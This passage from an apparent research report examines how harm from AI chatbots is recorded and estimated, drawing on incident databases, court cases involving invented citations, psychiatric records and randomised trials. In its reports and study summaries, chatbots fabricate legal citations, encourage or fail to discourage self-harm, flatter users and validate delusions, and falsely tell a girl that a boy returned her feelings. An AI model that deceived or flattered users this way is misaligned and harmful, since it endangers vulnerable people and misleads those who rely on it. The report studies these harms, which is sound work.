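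Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court has found or strongly implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. The database had passed 500 cases by November 2025, when the tracker of injury suits listed 13. Its entries are also better established, because nearly all of them rest on something a judge wrote after looking into the matter, while injury complaints contain allegations.

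This kind of error is well recorded because of how courts work. It can enter the record during an existing case, without a death or a new lawsuit. The opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes in the filing and can check citations quickly, because anyone can look up the reference for a real decision. The judge has a duty to get the law right and often publishes what went wrong.

Few people check an essay or a business report as closely as a court filing, so we can't conclude from Charlotin's list that chatbots invent more sources for lawyers than for students or consultants. The list is also incomplete for courts, because it can't include invented sources that nobody noticed.

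The number of entries may rise because judges who have read about invented citations start to look for them, and because an opponent who finds one gains an advantage.

Injury suits depend on someone checking the chatbot's answers too, but that usually happens only after something terrible, as when a family goes through the phone of a son who has died. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check ordinary news answers without waiting for an injury, but no comparable routine exists for most of the advice people take from chatbots. If hospitals asked emergency patients whether they had consulted a chatbot first, and read the conversations of those who agreed, they would probably find cases like Winters's that no lawyer has heard of, and also patients who came in because a chatbot told them to.

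## What AI incident databases record and leave out

An incident usually needs only a news story to be included in an AI incident database, while a lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff and a willing lawyer. The databases can therefore include smaller harms than lawsuits do, as well as harm to people who never used a chatbot, such as a woman whose face someone puts into a fake video. Researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC.

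### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 84% came from 123 named contributors.

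The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm beyond "ordinary friction", and at least one adequate source. A system counts as a cause if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The harm doesn't have to be serious, and even a faulty court filing that a lawyer later corrected can qualify.

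If a newspaper reported that a man had a stroke after a chatbot told him he no longer needed his blood-pressure tablets, database editors would create an entry. If his family sued a year later, the editors would add news of the lawsuit to the same entry. If he had ignored the advice, they would normally treat the chatbot's advice as a product error or an "issue", their label for a hazard that hasn't yet led to an incident.

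The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks the ten most similar existing entries for duplicates.

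This system finds far more than the volunteers do. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. But it gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A suicide that makes the news in April, a lawsuit in August and a court hearing in November could become three entries. The OECD switched to this method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so differences between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect the change in method.

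AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on manual submission and review. It defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Because the event must be sudden, the definition excludes gradual harms, such as a student's writing getting slightly worse each month.

MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident by cause, intent, type of risk and severity. It adds no cases of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) had introduced a similar tool on the database's blog. MIT reports that its model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The model labels about half of all incidents as intentional and puts more incidents under "malicious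 actors" than under any other type of risk, mostly for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

These totals cover every kind of AI, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The tracker's evidence that AI harm comes mostly from criminals is therefore largely about fake videos rather than chatbot conversations.

### What the entries are about

A similar problem affects the most detailed study of generative AI in these databases, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The study combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents that involved systems producing text, images, audio or video. It left out the OECD monitor because the monitor selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two researchers then coded each incident for the harm involved, who suffered it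 and what had gone wrong.

Malicious use played a part in 198 incidents (40%), and hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, in 56 (11%). Most incidents harmed people or groups who hadn't been using the system. This seems to weaken all three views of chatbot harm, since they are mainly about what happens to users.

Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced text. Most of the malicious cases were deepfakes, such as impersonations of company executives to steal money and pornographic images of people made without their knowledge. Among text systems, hallucination was a common failure and the most frequent cause of harm to the people who used or ran them. The databases are therefore better evidence of ordinary chatbot mistakes than the overall totals suggest.

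The databases also record harm to people other than the user, which chat logs tend to miss. They can do so because they draw on press reports, and journalists can start from the victim rather than the chat.

When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as though the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable way to map risks, but it means that harm is unconfirmed in some of the 499 incidents.

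A larger and more recent study is about children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly came to harm or was at risk of it. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them (86%), AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The most common harms to individual children were these:

| Harm to the child | Incidents | Most frequent type |
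|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualisation (316) |
| Psychological | 409 | Addiction or compulsive use (79) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical and health | 85 | Bodily injury |

Jiao and colleagues also assigned each incident one main failure. The largest group, with 398 incidents, was the use of AI in ways that broke the norms of its setting, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds. Malicious use accounted for 228 incidents and hallucination for 47. In another 146, the main failure was overreliance or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human. That group includes the suicide of Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI.

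Many of the other incidents did not involve chatbots. In one, a weapons scanner at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

They also caution against reading the ranking of harms as a measure of how dangerous each one is. Fake nude pictures of classmates leave victims, a culprit and a police report, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never involve a specific event that a journalist could report. Because one automated monitor supplied 86% of the cases, the ranking mostly reflects what that monitor picks up from the news.

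### From 2 entries to 12

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in reporting from changes in harm. They compared how often chatbots in 2024 and 2025 encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support for them.

The researchers began with the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to pick out entries that fully matched the question, then looked through the matches. The model found two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. In a small check on chatbot incidents, it agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another.

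Both of the 2024 entries were about individual suicides. In 2025, only six of the 12 entries were about individual cases. The other six were *composite reports*, which describe a general pattern or a test rather than one event. Three covered safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous replies. The rest were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

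Composite reports can greatly distort a count. The language model also estimated how many harms each entry represented, and its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot characters. Anyone comparing only the yearly totals would conclude that harm had grown at least 5,000-fold.

The OECD monitor had even more composite reports and duplicates. After the researchers removed them, its matches fell from eight to one for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025.

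| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, after removing composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

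After the clean-up, both databases show a threefold rise, the same as the estimated growth in relevant conversations. This is consistent with people using chatbots more and chatbots becoming no more dangerous, but the match could easily be due to chance. If eight cases were equally likely to fall in either year, 2025 would get six or more about 14% of the time.

The clean-up may also have removed real harms. The first eight injury suits against OpenAI, all filed by November 2025, concern five deaths, yet the cleaned OECD data for 2025 contain only four harms. Plaintiffs filed seven of those suits on the same day, and an article about all seven could be mistaken for a composite report, though it describes several real deaths. A careful researcher would split such an article into separate cases.

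Editing rules can also change the count. Under Atherton and McGregor's current guide, test failures and patterns without identifiable events generally count as issues rather than incidents. Applying those rules strictly would have removed perhaps half of the 12 entries from 2025.

### Where the 4 million comes from

The figures in the last two rows of the table don't come from either database. Mengesha and colleagues built them in three steps:

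1. *Users.* They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and scaled the number up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
2. *Relevant conversations.* They multiplied these numbers by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Added up over each year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
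3. *Harmful replies.* They multiplied again by a failure rate from OpenAI's tests. It was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

An estimated 2.4 million conversations contained a harmful reply in 2024, and 4 million did in 2025. The average failure rate fell from 60% to 33% because OpenAI introduced better models partway through 2025. Recorded incidents rose sixfold while the estimated harm rate nearly halved.

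If both figures are right, the chance of a case being recorded must have risen. Recorded cases equal exposure times harm rate times inclusion probability, so

change in inclusion probability = 6 / (3 × 0.55) ≈ 3.6

With only the individual cases, the increase is 3 instead of 6, and the inclusion probability rises by a factor of about 1.8. A rise of that size is plausible because Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, which gave journalists a reason to look for similar cases.

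The estimates in the millions are probably too high, because the failure rates of 60%, 20% and 8% come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, not from average traffic. If the real rates were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 harmful replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. An "undesired" reply may also have left the user no worse off.

Other assumptions could push the estimate in the opposite direction. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question was about suicidal thoughts and self-harm in general. One person may also have several such conversations in a week. The method also assumes that companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and built to be agreeable, behave like ChatGPT.

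The trend is more reliable than the totals, since an error that inflates both years equally cancels out. But the failure rate may have fallen less than the estimate suggests. Mental health experts who compared OpenAI's October 2025 model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide, while the estimate assumes a fall of 87%, from 60% to 8%. With the experts' figure, the average failure rate in 2025 would have been roughly 20 to 30% lower than in 2024, instead of 45% lower.

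The total number of harmful replies probably rose too. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, about 44% of the year's relevant conversations took place before August, while the older model was still in use. Even if chatbots had given no harmful replies from August on, the 2025 total would have been about a third higher than 2024's. This assumes that the chatbots of early 2024 failed about as often as GPT-4o, but Mengesha and colleagues had no data on those earlier models.

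Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful replies fell by more than 80%, from roughly 640,000 in July to 110,000 in October, yet someone who compared only the two years would see growing harm. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect reversals within a period.

They also tested how errors in the estimates would affect their conclusion, allowing the harm figures to be off by a factor of about two and the exposure figures by about 1.5. In 59% of their simulations, exposure rose and the harm rate fell. In 10% both rose, and in 32% the trends were too weak to classify. The evidence therefore favours a falling harm rate but is far from conclusive, and it gives even less support to any claim about how many people came to harm.

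### What gets into the news

A harm enters one of these databases only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part, keeps some record and tells a person who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the story, which must also fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues expect these requirements to favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who have the means and the will to speak out.

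The people who run the databases largely agree that coverage is uneven. Atherton and McGregor write that the databases probably overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so overrepresents whatever grabs attention or fits a current debate. Hoffmann also writes that some harms rarely appear as individual incidents, such as harm to education from overreliance on AI and harm to human relationships from AI companions. These are among the main worries about everyday use.

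Applying the database's rules to some everyday cases shows why.

| Case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief with an invented citation | Incident, dated to the day of the filing |
| A user reads a wrong answer and ignores it | Product error or issue |
| A survey finds that one adult in ten blames a chatbot for a problem | Issue, because it identifies no particular event |
| A student writes a little worse after a year of chatbot essays | No entry, because nothing happened on a particular day |

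The student's loss may well be larger than the lawyer's embarrassment, but incident databases leave it out because there is no event to record. Lowering the severity threshold wouldn't change that.

Everyday harms that qualify for a database may still go unreported once they stop being news. The first lawyer to cite invented cases made headlines around the world, but later incidents probably got less coverage. Li and colleagues found 56 incidents of hallucination of any kind across two databases, while Damien Charlotin's specialist list of court decisions about AI-invented material had passed 500 by November 2025. The two counts come from different dates and use different rules, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what the press missed, but it suggests how much a dedicated search can find for a single kind of error.

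*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake with thousands of them, even if it makes that mistake only rarely. The editors file repeats as "variants" of a known incident. This keeps the database tidy, but someone still has to report each repeat, and newspapers have little reason to keep covering the same mistake.

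Coverage also depends on who has time to submit articles. Most contributors send in stories they come across, although some run searches or set up alerts. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted one. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, so counting reports instead of incidents would give famous cases even more weight.

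If one of the most active contributors took a year off, the database could show a drop in harm. New reports showed a similar dip in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limits in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

The OECD's automated monitor doesn't rely on volunteers, but what it records still depends on what editors choose to print. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's material into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A theme's share can fall while the related harm grows, if reporters turn to newer topics.

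### Estimating what both databases miss

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists, called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

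N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose database A has 60 chatbot incidents, database B has 50, and 30 are in both. A contains 30 of B's 50 incidents, or 60%. If B's incidents are typical, A contains 60% of all incidents, so the total is 60 / 0.6, or 100. Together the databases list 80 different incidents, which would leave only 20 missing from both.

The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate the total number of incidents only if appearing in one doesn't make a case more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases almost certainly don't meet that condition. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from the three main databases and could represent each entry with a single media article.

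Now suppose that 10,000 harms occurred and newspapers covered 100 of them. Database A records 60 of those 100 and database B records 50, with 30 in both. The estimate is again 100, which is correct for harms that reached the press but only a hundredth of those that occurred. Adding a third database that relied on the same newspapers would make this underestimate look more certain.

The cleaned self-harm data show how misleading this could be. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases from 2025, and the OECD monitor had three. If the six included all three, the formula would give a total of six cases (6 × 3 / 3). The AI Incident Database would then appear complete, even though well over 100,000 Americans a week may have shown signs of suicidal planning in conversations with chatbots that year.

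A list compiled from a source other than press reports would be much more useful. If hospitals asked emergency patients about chatbot advice and found 200 cases of harm, six of which were also among the 60 in database A, the estimated total would be 60 × 200 / 6, or 2,000. That would probably still be too low, because a hospital admission makes a news story more likely, and people who lost money or practice wouldn't be in hospital. But the small overlap would at least show that the press had missed most of the cases.

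Researchers would also need to identify the same case in both lists. This would be hard if the second list were the support group reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, because many people in them would want to stay anonymous. Duplicate and composite reports also make matching harder. If a database splits one death into three entries and only one matches the hospital's record, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too high.

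### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists, as it has in aviation, where investigators examine accidents whether or not the press covers them. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the AI laws in place as of May 2026 and found reporting duties in only three jurisdictions.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and organisations that deploy the systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
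| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar handful | Much the same |

The two American laws would exclude nearly all the harm in this dispute, including most of the gravest. A teenager's suicide, though devastating for the family, isn't harm on a catastrophic scale as these laws use the term, and wrong medical advice to one patient is even further from it.

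The European reporting duties are broader. A stroke after bad advice from a chatbot might count as a serious incident, but the company would first have to hear about it and accept that its product was involved. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the definition of "serious" still excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The practice a student misses by relying on a chatbot, or a friendship that cools after a chatbot sides with one friend, would almost certainly not qualify. Mandatory reports would therefore overrepresent rare disasters even more than press reports do.

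Outsiders may not see what the reports show. The American laws don't require public disclosure. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no one has a duty to combine or publish them. A regulator could compare the reports with a public database and estimate how many cases both had missed, but independent researchers couldn't.

Voluntary disclosure by companies has supplied little of the missing information. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has tagged public responses from the companies that built or deployed the system involved. Richards and colleagues found such a response for only 5.8% of new incidents.

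Another part of the European rules may be better suited to everyday harm. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor their products after release, and a code of practice contains a similar measure for the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither specifies how to analyse the data. A company could meet such a duty by counting complaints, which would repeat the problems of incident reporting. It could also contact a random sample of people a month after they asked a chatbot a health question, find out what they did with the answer, and compare them with similar people who hadn't asked one. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, including those in self-harm conversations, should be studied using surveys and platform data.

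## Whether the chatbot causes the harm or is where it becomes visible

About a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and some of them would be suicidal, manic or lonely whatever it wrote. England and Wales had 11.4 suicides per 100,000 people in 2023, according to Butt, Randall and colleagues in *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, a chapter of England's official mental health survey. If a billion users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 114,000 suicides a year, or 2,200 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would leave behind a recent conversation, and in some of those conversations the chatbot would have replied badly. So disturbing transcripts would exist even if no reply had ever changed what anyone did.

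### Four possible roles

Suppose a woman attempts suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. To decide what role the chatbot played, you need to know what would have happened without it and what would have happened if it had replied better.

- The chatbot *caused* the harm if she would not have made the attempt without it.
- It *worsened* the harm if she would have made an attempt anyway, but the conversations made it more dangerous.
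- It *failed to prevent* the harm if she would have made the same attempt without a chatbot, but a better reply would have stopped her.
- It *merely recorded* the harm if she would have made the same attempt whatever it replied.

A chatbot can be one of several causes of a harm. For example, a woman might attempt suicide after losing her job and being encouraged by a chatbot, when neither alone would have led her to do it.

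Each role predicts a different result from two experiments.

| Role | Give people a chatbot that replies badly | Replace it with one that replies well |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | More cases | Fewer cases |
| Worsens | Graver cases | Milder cases |
| Fails to prevent | No change | Fewer cases |
| Merely records | No change | No change |

Comparing a good chatbot with a bad one can't show whether the bad one causes harm or fails to prevent it, because there would be fewer cases with the good one either way. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with people who have no chatbot. All four roles probably occur among a billion users, so the dispute is about how common each one is.

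### Suicidal thoughts in chats and in the population

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent should be compared with the rate in the general population. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025 about the previous year.

| In the past year | Adults | Aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
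| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% | 2.9% |

In 2023, a separate online survey in CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts and Knowing Someone Who Died by Suicide Among Adults* also found that 5.3% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide.

The 0.15% is only a twelfth of the 1.8% of adults who made a plan, but one figure covers a week and the other a year. If chatbots had no effect and their users resembled American adults, the link would be roughly

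weekly rate in chats = yearly rate × (weeks affected / 52) × share who tell the chatbot

SAMHSA's figures don't include how many weeks of the year people who make a plan are in that state, so ChatGPT's rate could be above or below the population's. If the average is 13 weeks, 0.45% of adults are in that state in any given week, and the chat rate would be 0.15% if a third of them told ChatGPT. If the average is only two weeks, the weekly figure is 0.07%, and ChatGPT's rate is twice what the survey would predict even if everyone told it. The two rates match if the average is 4.3 weeks and everyone tells ChatGPT.

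The share of people with suicidal thoughts who tell a chatbot about them is just as uncertain. Interviewers in England asked people about suicidal thoughts face to face, then had them answer again on a laptop. Butt and colleagues found that people generally reported more on the laptop. Of the English adults who had ever attempted suicide, 48.4% sought no help after the latest attempt. Some people may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, while others may avoid the subject because they expect the chatbot to respond with a hotline number.

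A higher rate of suicidal thoughts in chats than in the general population wouldn't show that chatbots cause them. Headway's *Nearly 1 in 5 people seeking mental health care* (2026) covers 189,225 first appointments for mental health care in the United States, at which 18.6% of patients reported suicidal thoughts. That is far above the population rate, but treatment can't have been the cause because it hadn't begun. People with such thoughts are more likely to seek care, and they may also be more likely to open a chatbot late at night.

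A lower rate wouldn't show that chatbots cause no harm either. Suppose 0.45% of a billion ChatGPT users are planning suicide in a given week, a third of them tell ChatGPT, and ChatGPT caused a tenth of the crises. Only 0.15% of users would mention such plans in their chats, but ChatGPT would have caused 450,000 crises.

Trends are a little more informative. SAMHSA reports that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all declined among Americans aged 12 to 25 between 2021 and 2025, the years in which chatbots became popular. That makes a large harmful effect on young people unlikely, unless something else improved their mental health by more than chatbots harmed it. But a small effect could easily go unnoticed. About 738,000 American adolescents attempted suicide in 2025, so a thousand extra attempts because of chatbots would raise the total by 0.14%. In England, the share of adults who had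 suicidal thoughts in the past year rose from 3.8% in 2000 to 6.7% in 2023/4, but ChatGPT was too new to explain much of that rise.

### Searches of psychiatric records

Unlike chat logs, psychiatric records describe people whom a clinician has examined. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven of the cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidality or self-harm, and five eating disorders.

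The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as learning about their condition or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for help with practical tasks.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a newer American study, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to April 2026 and found 28 patients with psychosis whose notes described a chatbot making their symptoms worse. The researchers sorted these cases by the chatbot's apparent role.

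| Role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: validated distorted ideas the patient already had | 18 |
| Object: became the focus of the patient's delusions | 6 |
| Catalyst: set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

On this evidence, chatbots worsened psychosis much more often than they started it. The chatbot might have had no effect in the six "object" cases, since a person who is already psychotic can build a delusion around whatever they encounter. But the raters worked from clinicians' notes and agreed on only 83% of cases before a third person settled the rest, so the three "catalyst" cases are a weak basis for any estimate.

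Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychosis patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. This suggests that the early phase of the illness is especially risky. Most had earlier troubles, though, since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment. The illness may also have come before the heavy chatbot use.

The paper's prevalence figure of 0.013% is 28 out of 215,712 patients. The paper describes the 215,712 in one place as people receiving mental health care and in another as people with a psychosis diagnosis. The first description is far more plausible for a single medical centre, and if it is correct, the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher than 0.013%.

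Both searches probably missed most chatbot use. If the Danish patients used ChatGPT at the worldwide rate of about 10%, roughly 5,400 of them used it, and the notes mention that use for about 2% of those. As many as 77% of American psychologists in a later survey said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

Clinicians are also more likely to record chatbot use that seems connected to a patient's illness than unrelated use, such as asking for a recipe. The 38 possible harms among 126 patients therefore don't mean that chatbots harm 30% of the psychiatric patients who use them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology, but calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". Asking every patient about chatbots at admission,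 as the Vanderbilt team recommends, would reduce both selective recording and the number of missed cases.

### How the log shapes the story

A chatbot can look like the main cause of a breakdown because it leaves the best record. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a boy returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

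The disturbing log matches the content of her delusions, which suggests that the chatbot influenced what she believed. But she also had a week of cold symptoms, no sleep, fluctuating confusion, a fast heartbeat and a slight fever, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively. If her parents had never opened the phone, the same illness might have been recorded without any mention of AI.

Other causes of harm may leave no record. If classmates bully a boy in the corridor and he tells a chatbot about it that night, his parents can later read everything the chatbot wrote, but they have no transcript of what his classmates said.

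The questions on a form also affect what is reported. Among the 185 reports to a support group that Morrin and colleagues studied, 54.7% of the first-hand accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the accounts from relatives and others. The form for relatives had no question about diagnoses. The raters also suspected a first mental illness 27 percentage points more often in the relatives' accounts. A reader who saw only the relatives' accounts would conclude that chatbots mostly harm people who were previously healthy.

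Press reports usually reflect what families believe. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* cautions that descriptions of dependence in these stories come from relatives and journalists, not from validated measures. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 press cases. The time from first using the chatbot to the outcome ranged from under 48 hours to months. A breakdown within two days suggests the person was already unwell.

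Journalists can also choose which clinicians' experiences to ask about. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their experiences, which Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) calls overwhelmingly negative. In the Danish notes, by contrast, seemingly constructive use was nearly as common as possible harm.

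Clinicians who have the full history often conclude that the harm had several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A doctor who hasn't seen the chat log can miss the chatbot's part entirely. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it.

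### Trials of sustained use

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. The ones so far mostly measure loneliness, attachment and mood.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" named Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, and there was no sign that it made them lonelier.

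In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the result as no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

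The largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), found that chatbots created attachment. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or government policy.

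People with a warm version reported six points more sadness at parting from it on a 100-point scale. They were also more likely to start wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern. When the warm version was combined with emotional topics, there was one additional person for every 11. This is experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment as well as attract people already prone to it, although the pattern isn't an injury in itself.

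The warm versions had no detectable effect on mental health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with mental health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The emotional group's mental health was about the same as theirs, and the policy group's was slightly better. Those who discussed emotional topics may therefore have missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm, although people weren't randomly assigned to the one-conversation study.

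*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad week could have produced both the loneliness and the longer chats. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but this drop can't be attributed to ChatGPT either, because everyone in the study had a chatbot.

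Longer studies have the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Chatbots may be displacing friends, but these measurements all come from the same survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its original participants.

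None of these trials can show whether chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI study averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, far less than a delusional conversation that lasts all night. The trials are also far too small. A trial would need about 185,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicide attempts from the American adult rate of 0.9% a year. The results are evidence against large average effects on loneliness within a month, but a chatbot could have no effect on the average user and still severely harm one in 100,000.

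### Before and after a model changes

If chatbots cause or worsen crises, a worse model should lead to more of them. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery. But the number of users was also growing. If ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users in the 17 months of the study before the release and 500 million in the 23 months after it, a constant risk per user would put 87% of the cases after the release, close to the actual 86%.

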